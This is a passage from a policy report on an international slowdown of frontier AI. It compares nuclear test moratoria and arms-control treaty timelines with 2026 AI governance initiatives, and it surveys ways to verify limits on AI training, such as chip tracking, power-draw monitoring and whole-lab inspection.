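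Even that sum would only be an authorisation, which permits Congress to spend money later. Science budgets for 2027 were still unsettled in November, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. CAISI has not received a larger appropriation in the eight months since Mythos.

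Mythos caused a lot of activity in Washington, but most of it bypassed the specialists. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks, and the White House formed a task force. An executive order in June created a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The companies made voluntary commitments in September.

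Britain's institute was in a better position to benefit when ministers became worried, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also been the prime minister's AI adviser. Sunak, a Conservative, founded the institute, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. On 30 November the second of them, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. A week earlier, the work and pensions ministry had suffered a cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

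Incidents therefore seem to help an expert body that already has political support, but they do not reliably create that support. Incidents would continue during a slowdown, since people would go on using models as capable as Mythos. But officials can only respond to incidents they hear about. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

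The stronger reason to worry about a complete halt is that testers would have no new models to practise on. US health officials had a similar problem with their 2017 rules on dangerous virus research, because there were too few proposals to try the rules out on. Pacing would avoid this if developers had to submit each new model for testing before going further.

Britain and the United States each took about a year to publish a first test, and Britain took three years to reach its present speed. The AI Futures Project estimated that a strict limit on research compute would also cause a delay of about a year. A government starting from nothing could publish its first results in that time if it paid for the staff at the start. The 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay even the later of Lifland's two milestones by no more than five months, less than half the time either country took to publish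 its first test.

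## Nuclear test moratoria and the time treaties take

Even a government with a well-staffed AI institute needs an international agreement to slow a developer in another country, and rival powers have usually taken years to reach one. Nuclear testing is a useful precedent because the nuclear powers twice stopped testing before they had a treaty. The first halt, from 1958 to 1961, ended without a treaty. The second began in the early 1990s and has lasted more than three decades in the largest nuclear powers, although the treaty meant to make it permanent is still not in force.

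### The halt of 1958

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill" in testing in April 1954, a month after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb hit a Japanese fishing boat. Governments then argued for four years, partly about whether anyone could catch a country that cheated. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first settle whether cheating could be detected.

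The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August, with delegations from four Western and four communist countries. Atmospheric tests were easier to detect, because instruments can pick up their radioactive debris and sound waves from far away. Instruments can detect a well-contained underground test mainly by the shaking it causes, and thousands of earthquakes a year cause similar shaking.

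To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied mainly on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every seismograph should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some instruments first record a push and others a pull. The method fails when the first wave is too weak to stand out from the background noise.

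The experts agreed on a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. They expected it to recognise about 90% of the earthquakes on land that were as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. That would leave inspectors 20 to 100 suspicious events a year to investigate. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations started on 31 October. Britain did the same, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November.

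The scientific agreement lasted about four months. The experts had based their conclusions about underground tests almost entirely on one small American explosion. The United States set off several more just before the halt, and in January 1959 its negotiators reported that the signals from these tests were weaker than expected. The planned network would perform at about 20 kilotons only as well as the experts had promised it would at 5. American physicists then calculated that setting off an explosion in a huge underground cavity could, in theory, muffle it by a factor of about 300. Soviet negotiators refused for most of the year to reopen the experts' conclusions.

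A White House panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner concluded that seismology was too small and poorly funded to resolve the dispute. In late 1959 the US Defense Department began a research programme called Vela Uniform, which supported university seismologists and paid for identical instruments at about 120 stations in some 60 countries. The first stations opened in 1961, and installation continued until about 1967. The programme had a clear task and government funding, but the moratorium ended several years before the stations were all installed.

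The halt also made the research harder because seismologists needed underground explosions of known size and location to calibrate their instruments, and the negotiators could not agree on rules for research explosions. The first nuclear test dedicated to Vela Uniform took place in October 1963, two years after the moratorium ended. A complete halt to training would create a similar problem for people who want to test methods of detecting AI training.

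The moratorium rested only on the three governments' own statements. Eisenhower's one-year commitment ran out at the end of 1959, and he said the United States would then be free to resume testing but would give notice. France, which had made no commitment, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume and set off a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, so it had evidently been preparing during the talks. The United States resumed small underground tests within weeks but did not begin a full atmospheric series until April 1962.

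### A treaty without underground tests

The two sides never agreed on how many suspicious events inspectors could investigate. Soviet leaders regarded inspections as a cover for spying. By early 1963 they would accept two or three a year on their territory, while the United States had lowered its demand from about 20 to 7. Besides this gap of four or five inspections, the two sides had not agreed on what an inspector could do after arriving.

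The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more eager for an agreement. In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow. They left out underground tests and agreed on a ban on all others in ten days. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. It required no inspections, because each country could use its own equipment to monitor for tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

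In April 1959, Eisenhower offered a ban limited to atmospheric tests, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned it down. The four-year wait for a similar treaty therefore had little to do with monitoring technology. It also had little to do with the moratorium, which had ended almost two years before the treaty was ready. The return of heavy fallout in 1961 and 1962 probably did more to increase public support for a ban than the moratorium had.

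Barnett counted the 1958 halt among the lasting moratoria. But the halt had also covered underground tests, and the treaty kept only the part that each side could verify on its own. Most of the fallout stopped, but the arms race continued, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

### The second halt and the treaty of 1996

In 1976, while underground tests continued, a UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts. The group's job was to design and test a system through which countries could exchange seismic data, and it did not have to decide whether a complete ban was a good idea. It ran a first worldwide trial in 1984 and a second in 1991. By the third, which began in January 1995, stations were sending data continuously to a prototype international centre near Washington.

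The members also had better methods than the experts of 1958. Research after Vela had shown, for example, that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the earth's interior, the earthquake produces stronger waves along the surface. And any event deeper than anyone can drill must be natural.

Testing stopped for political reasons. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, and Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium a year later. France followed in April 1992. The US Congress then imposed a nine-month halt, allowed at most 15 tests after that, and banned testing from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested. The law also required a plan for a complete international ban by the same date. President Clinton extended the halt and never used the 15 tests.

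Negotiations on a test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. In May 1995 countries without nuclear weapons agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and in the same decisions the nuclear powers accepted 1996 as the deadline for the ban. China kept testing until July 1996, and France broke its moratorium for several months. India blocked the final text in the negotiating conference, where every member had a veto, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, thirty-two months after the talks began.

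The negotiators could work that quickly partly because the scientists had spent eighteen years preparing. A moratorium did not bring about most of that preparation, since the scientists' group had already worked for fourteen years when the Soviet Union stopped testing. The group's costs were modest, and governments that opposed a ban could take part without committing to one.

The treaty has still not taken effect, because all 44 countries it names as having nuclear technology must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left the treaty without nine of the 44, including China and the United States.

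The monitoring system works even though the treaty has not taken effect. In November 1996 the signatories created a preparatory commission in Vienna to build it. Signatories have paid for it every year since, including some that never ratified the treaty. About nine-tenths of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories now operate. The system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was smaller than one kiloton, far below the 5 kilotons that negotiators had argued over in 1959. However, the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

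### How long other agreements took

The test bans are only two cases, and the final ten days in Moscow and the thirty-year wait for ratification are both extremes. Eight other agreements give a better idea of how long treaties usually take. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made such checks compulsory for most countries. SALT I capped the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and START I cut long-range weapons. Two conventions banned biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

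The table below gives durations in years. A mandate here means the UN or conference decision, or the agreement between the parties, that began serious negotiations.

| Agreement | First proposal | Proposal to mandate | Mandate to signature | Signature to entry into force | Entry into force to first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | December 1953 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | about 5 |
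| NPT | October 1958 | 7.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | about 2 |
| SALT I | January 1964 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.4 | no inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | no inspections |
| Its verification protocol | September 1991 | 3.0 | failed after 6.8 | – | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | September 1969 | 10.5 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| INF Treaty | December 1979 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
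| START I | May 1982 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Montreal Protocol | April 1983 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 | no inspections |
| Median, without the failed protocol | | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. SALT I is dated here from President Johnson's proposal to freeze the number of missiles and bombers. Starting from his 1967 letter asking Moscow for talks would make the first stage about three years shorter. The chemical weapons mandate is dated from the working group of 1980, which did not get full negotiating powers until 1984.

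The five agreements with inspections took between 8 and 28 years from proposal to first inspection, with a median of nearly 13. Adding up the medians for each stage gives about seven years, which is too optimistic because an agreement that is quick at one stage can be slow at another. For all eight agreements, the median time to entry into force was 8.6 years from first proposal and 4.8 years from mandate.

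The choice of cases also makes treaties look faster than they are, because people remember and study the ones that succeeded. The list omits the protocol on biological weapons, the complete test ban, and the proposed ban on making nuclear material for weapons, none of which is in force. The last of these got a mandate in 1995 and has still not had real negotiations. Including all three raises the median time from mandate to entry into force from 4.8 years to 6.5. Including proposals that never got a mandate would raise it further, but nobody has a complete list of those.

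These cases are also somewhat biased in the other direction. Most come from the Cold War and required two hostile powers to limit their main weapons. Governments sign many minor technical agreements much faster. But a limit on frontier AI would affect something that the United States and China both consider essential to their economic and military strength, so the slow cases seem more relevant.

### What set the pace

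Political will explains most of the time between mandate and signature. The INF talks opened in November 1981, broke off for more than a year after the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983, and were still deadlocked in early 1987. That February, Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from a dispute over missile defences, and he and Reagan signed the treaty in December. Little had changed technically, except that the Soviet Union would now accept inspectors on its territory.

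Having few parties did not make the talks faster. The three agreements between Washington and Moscow took 3.9, 6.0 and 9.1 years from mandate to signature, while four of the five agreements with many parties took less than three years. But the United States and the Soviet Union had written much of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention together, so the other countries were mostly joining a deal the two powers had already made. Neither treaty required the two powers to give up weapons they still much wanted. The number of parties seems to matter less than whether the strongest ones have to accept limits.

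Technical preparation affected what governments could include in a treaty once they were ready to agree. In 1963 they wanted a test ban but could monitor only part of one. By 1994 the scientists had a tested design for monitoring the rest. The biological weapons protocol is an example of weaker preparation. Governments spent more than six years drafting it, but violations were hard to detect because biological research uses ordinary equipment and a small hidden weapons programme looks much like a vaccine laboratory. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose companies' secrets. Political hostility also played a part, but opponents of the test ban in 1996 had a harder time arguing that cheats would not be caught.

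Preparation also explains the differences in the last column of the table. The IAEA had to invent its inspection system after it opened, so it took about five years to inspect anything. The United States created an inspection agency in January 1988, five months before the INF Treaty took effect, and its inspectors were at Soviet sites a month after the treaty took effect. The chemical weapons organisation had four years to recruit and train people while countries ratified the convention, and it began inspecting within weeks of the convention taking effect. In the last two cases, preparation added little delay because people did it while waiting for the treaty to take effect.

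Ratification was often quick but could be unpredictable. START I took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had some of its weapons, had to join. The test ban can't enter into force until 44 listed countries ratify it, so any one of them can block it. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because it required ratification by only eleven countries, as long as they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. It also let the parties tighten existing limits later by a vote, without ratifying them again, which would be especially useful for AI.

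### The AI initiatives of 2026

At the end of 2026, governments were discussing frontier AI in several places, but none of these discussions had reached negotiations on a binding treaty.

The United Nations held the broadest talks on governing AI. An advisory body called for global governance of AI in 2023, and in September 2024 member states approved a Global Digital Compact that provided for a dialogue on it. At the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as reported in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. A scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report on the same day. The next session is in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

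The UN thus took 22 months to get from a mandate to the first meeting of a forum that cannot bind anyone. In the 1950s, governments took only about a month longer to write and sign the IAEA's statute. The forum did give a voice to countries that had none, since 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

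On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a more ambitious proposal at a summit in Barbados. He called on member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. He had warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

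His proposal is still at the first stage in the table. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue it for eleven of the twelve months. He also said national approaches could differ, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Allowing such differences makes a text easier to agree on within a year but less likely to slow anyone down.

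Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November. The governments include France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. Two weeks later President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, so others seem to have joined.

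The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training. Most of the other commitments are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

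The declaration could still support the kind of preparation the Group of Scientific Experts did. It refers to an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, which could help make results from different countries comparable. But comparing tests of models is different from checking whether a country is keeping within a limit, and none of the initiatives has assigned a technical group to design and try out a system for checking this.

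The United States and China have been talking separately. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the two governments that say much the same, except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government refers to AI.

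Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. By comparison, the first direct link between Washington and Moscow was working ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement for it in June 1963, but they had already settled what equipment to use and where it would go.

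Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said they wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He said on the same day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, so they are in more frequent contact than American and Soviet leaders were for most of the Cold War.

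### Would an AI agreement be faster or slower?

The most concrete argument that an AI treaty could be agreed quickly is that few companies can build frontier AI. Belfield points out that each item of equipment under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three. He proposes an agreement modelled on the NPT, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI. The test ban offered no comparable reward for joining. Governments that wanted chips would have a reason to join quickly, and those that stayed out would find it hard to catch up.

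Belfield's argument has weakened since he wrote it in 2024, because the United States already uses chips to compete with China. It tightened restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. He also said China was ordering few of the chips it was allowed to buy, as it tried to develop its own. If China succeeds, the offer of access will be worth much less, although Bessent thinks it is many years behind. Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous amounts of compute, and accepts that his proposals would make less sense if better algorithms changed that.

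Another argument for speed is that governments can start small. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, examined fifty older ways of holding people to account, from football referees to halts in stock trading. They found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The Partial Test Ban Treaty partly fits this idea, since negotiators dropped the hardest part and signed the rest. But governments took another 33 years to sign a complete ban, and they built thousands of new weapons in the meantime. An early agreement on reporting AI incidents could likewise be useful in itself without bringing a limit on development much closer.

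Some people expect agreements on AI to take longer than nuclear treaties did. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Amodei considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely, and thinks democracies can slow down only so much because they believe they must stay ahead of China. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have inspected each other before, and cite the missile inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1987. That example also supports those who expect a long wait, since the agreement came more than forty years into the nuclear arms race.

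AI also has features that arms negotiators mostly did not face. A nuclear explosion either happens or does not, and missile launchers can be counted, but people disagree about how to measure an AI model's capability and at what level it becomes dangerous. Frontier models also earn money for the companies that build them. The closest precedent for limiting such a profitable product is the Montreal Protocol, where the largest American manufacturer of ozone-depleting chemicals came to support international limits as it worked on substitutes. Leading AI companies have now asked for a slower pace too, although they have no substitute for frontier models to sell.

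AI technology is more concentrated than nuclear materials but changes far faster, and the speed seems more important. The test ban's negotiators could spend eighteen years preparing because a nuclear explosion in 1994 produced much the same signals as one in 1976. An AI agreement that took even five years to write could describe systems that nobody uses any more.

The durations in the table allow a rough forecast. If Guterres's November call counts as the first proposal, a treaty that took the median time at each stage would have a mandate in late 2028, be signed in early 2032 and enter into force in 2033. With the shortest time for each stage, a combination no agreement in the table achieved, it would enter into force in April 2029. Counting from the UN advisory body's call in 2023 does little to improve the forecast, because the proposal would already have waited longer than the median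 for a mandate.

Lifland and colleagues expect the full automation of AI research in 2027. Even if it came at the very end of that year, a treaty made at record speed would be more than fifteen months late, and one made at the median speed would be more than five years late. The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean estimate would be too short in either case. Reaching the 2029 agreement in Plan A would require close to record speed.

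The United States and China could save some of this time by making an agreement that doesn't need ratification. SALT I took effect about four months after it was signed, partly because its limits on offensive missiles were in an interim agreement that Congress could approve by simple majorities, rather than in a treaty that needed two-thirds of the Senate. An American president could also make a political commitment to China without asking Congress, but a later president could easily drop it.

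## Building the means to verify limits on AI development

By 1994, negotiators of the nuclear test ban could rely on a tested network of seismographs. Governments that wanted to limit AI training today would have much less to rely on. They would need to know where the other side's AI chips are, what those chips are running, and what the other side's researchers are working on. Some methods for finding this out are old and need only permission, while others are still prototypes or proposals.

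A gap in monitoring chips, training runs or research would make monitoring the other two less effective. Data centres use the same chips to train models and to run finished ones for users (inference), so counting chips does not show whether a new model is being trained. Even if inspectors could see every large training run, researchers might find methods that need so much less compute that a dangerous run would be too small to notice.

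### A draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to deal with all three. The United States and China would lead it, and it could last for decades. Its main limits are based on the total number of operations in a training run.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
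|---|---|
| Less than 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for the most capable models. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, so the treaty would forbid training runs as large as those several developers have already completed.

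Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, all 16 together would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this compute falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take fewer than 10^24 in a little over two years. The treaty restricts work on more capable general-purpose AI and work that would make the treaty harder to verify, but exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that the permitted medium-sized runs used only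 approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that the plan was technically sufficient but that the political will for it did not exist. They accept that under the plan the United States would give up its lead in AI and sensitive information might leak. Their main concern is alignment, but they also expect world leaders to want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

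### Finding the chips

Any such treaty would need several layers of checks, so that one may catch a cheat who gets past another.

| Layer | State at the end of 2026 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip production and sales | Companies have them, but there is no international register | No new technology needed |
| Remote checks of chip location | In limited use | No start date for Nvidia's wider requirement |
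| Inspection of declared data centres | Proposed, with precedents in arms control | Could begin at once, given consent |
| Sensors that detect training | Prototype | Years for most methods of this kind |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Not ready to use | Less than two years for one design |
| Audited reports of compute use | Proposed | Depends on companies and auditors |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowing | Familiar methods, but no international programme | No new technology needed |
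| Intelligence gathering | Exists | None |

Estimates of what these layers would cost are harder to find than estimates of how long they would take. Sorting the layers by whose cooperation they need may be more useful. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) divide ten methods into those a country can use alone, those that require the other side to admit inspectors, and those that require an agreement about hardware.

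New chips are the easiest to track. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Chips that have already left the factory are harder to track. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that smuggled chips may have no formal records. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but he thinks the number of chips elsewhere could grow large enough to matter.

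Chips could also report their own positions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that times how quickly a chip answers servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. The chips would need better protection against tampering before rival governments could rely on these answers. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia already has a tracking tool that covers 100,000 chips. It plans to require location checks from specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, but has not given a start date. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which could usually show that a chip had left the country but not which building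 it was in.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately, without new technology, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure none leave. They would have inspectors put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret data centres, because a hidden site may be hard to spot and several small sites may be able to work together as one large one.

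### Checking what the chips are running

The operator of a data centre can try to account for all its computing time. The operator gives inspectors a register of what each chip did, and they verify as much of it as they can. The operator then has to show that the unverified time is too short for a prohibited training run.

The unverified share of chip-hours has to be very small. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verified 99% of them, the remaining 72,000 would allow about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, at the same speed as before. That is thirteen times the draft treaty's lower threshold, and eight such months would exceed the upper one.

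Inspectors can check the register by repeating some of the work in it and comparing the results. A small sample can be enough. If 300 entries were false, re-running a random 1% of all entries would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one of them. But re-running entries cannot reveal work that the operator left out of the register. Both sides would also need a data centre they trusted with each other's code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

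They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas inference, such as answering a user's question, mostly sends out text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside, so the group would be useful for inference but of little use in a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip to compare the chip's memory with what the operator has declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

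The current supplied to a chip also reveals some information about what the chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to measure the current flowing to a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip, for 23.4 hours while it idled, trained models or ran them (inference). He fitted a statistical model only to the idling and inference data, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including those he had disguised in five different ways. When he hid training among permitted work, it detected all 188 episodes, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

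One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, a data centre with 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings. The method also depends on starting with an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if this recording was corrupt, the monitor could miss hidden training while appearing to work normally.

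### Checking research

Research leaves fewer physical traces than training, so inspectors would have to learn about it mostly from people. The draft treaty provides for interviewing researchers regularly, protecting whistleblowers and using national intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think monitoring research is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. A government would also find it hard to recruit many of the best researchers into a secret project without anyone noticing their absence.

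This layer may not stay useful for long. If AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs fewer people, so there are fewer to interview. The forecasts Scher and colleagues cited in 2025 had median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues expect full automation in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even a treaty made at record speed would not be ready by then.

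### Inspectors now or better hardware first

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the verification methods they had reviewed would take years to develop. If governments will refuse inspections until the equipment can protect their secrets, an international slowdown can't begin until that equipment has been developed.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary from August, presents the opposite view. It describes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use, and could question staff and examine the hardware. AI agents would help them search the records. According to the commentary, most of the necessary logs already exist because companies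 keep them for their own purposes.

Access on this scale would allow more precise rules than a limit on operations. Inspectors could check whether the jobs using the most compute were meant to make AI more capable. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or approve extra training for safety while refusing training that adds general capability. According to the commentary, this should support many years of delay, during which engineers could develop better equipment.

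Scher and Thiergart also think that access can often substitute for missing technology, so the two positions differ mostly on whether governments would allow that access.

Inspectors would see AI companies' secrets. AI Frontiers replies that a capable state can already steal most of them by hacking a company or bribing an employee, and that staff take ideas with them when they change jobs. This is a fair point about the present, but a thief gets only part of the material and cannot be sure what is missing. An inspector with full access could give a rival an orderly account of how a company trains its models, and the rival would keep that knowledge if the agreement collapsed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse as AI improves, because better analysis lets inspectors infer more from whatever they see, including things unrelated to the agreement.

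Hidden projects are a more serious weakness, since inspectors can examine only the laboratories they know about. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)*, a survey from Oxford, describes an "asymmetric burden of proof", in which a country can show what it is doing much more easily than it can show that it is doing nothing else. AI Frontiers proposes comparing manufacturers' sales with the chips at declared sites, then using satellite images and electricity data to look for any missing chips.

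Even very good accounting could miss many chips. If the two countries found the 98.5% that Plan A assumes, 150,000 out of every 10 million chips would still be missing, and Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000. The missing chips would probably not all belong to one owner, and anyone who collected them would need electricity, staff and years of secrecy. But inspectors who visited only the known laboratories would not find them. Military data centres are another gap, because governments may refuse to let inspectors in even if they have nothing to hide.

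Consent is the hardest of the three questions for whole-lab inspection. AI Frontiers argues that reckless development anywhere would endanger both countries, and points out that American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's warheads despite deep distrust. Daley answers that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where there is none. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become a permanent advantage has little reason to show its rival its progress. Nuclear inspections began after both sides had accepted that neither could win, and AI may not produce a similar balance.

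An agreement to admit Chinese inspectors would also require powers that the American government does not have over its own companies. CAISI, for example, tests models only with the companies' permission. Over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked in July for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Supporting that effort is a much smaller commitment than letting a foreign government read their messages.

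Money would be a smaller obstacle. IFP estimates that a specialist at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, and at that rate 300 inspectors would cost $105 million a year. Britain needed three years to build a technical staff of just over 100, so finding 300 suitable people might take longer than raising the money. Whole-lab inspection could begin without any inventions, but only after two governments had changed their minds, passed laws and hired people.

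Inspectors would also depend on the companies' own logs. That should work reasonably well when a government wants to catch a company breaking the rules. It would work less well if the government were helping the company cheat, which is the case Scher and Thiergart had in mind when they judged most tools unready. Inspectors would then want evidence from outside the company, such as readings from their own sensors.

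### Plan A's order of work

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes total transparency for AI research, so that inspectors would have few research secrets left to steal. To discourage cheating, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A (2026)*, a short summary, gives estimates of one to two years to develop the verification technology and about ten years before people could build up enough untraceable compute to get around it.

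*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) reports that the plan's verification supplement proposes building the tools in two stages. The first stage would show that monitored chips run only permitted, finished models. Inspectors might repeat a sample of the work or use zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically confirm a statement without revealing the data behind it. They would also need a way to account for undeclared work. The second stage would verify training, for example by checking that a run stayed within a limit on operations.

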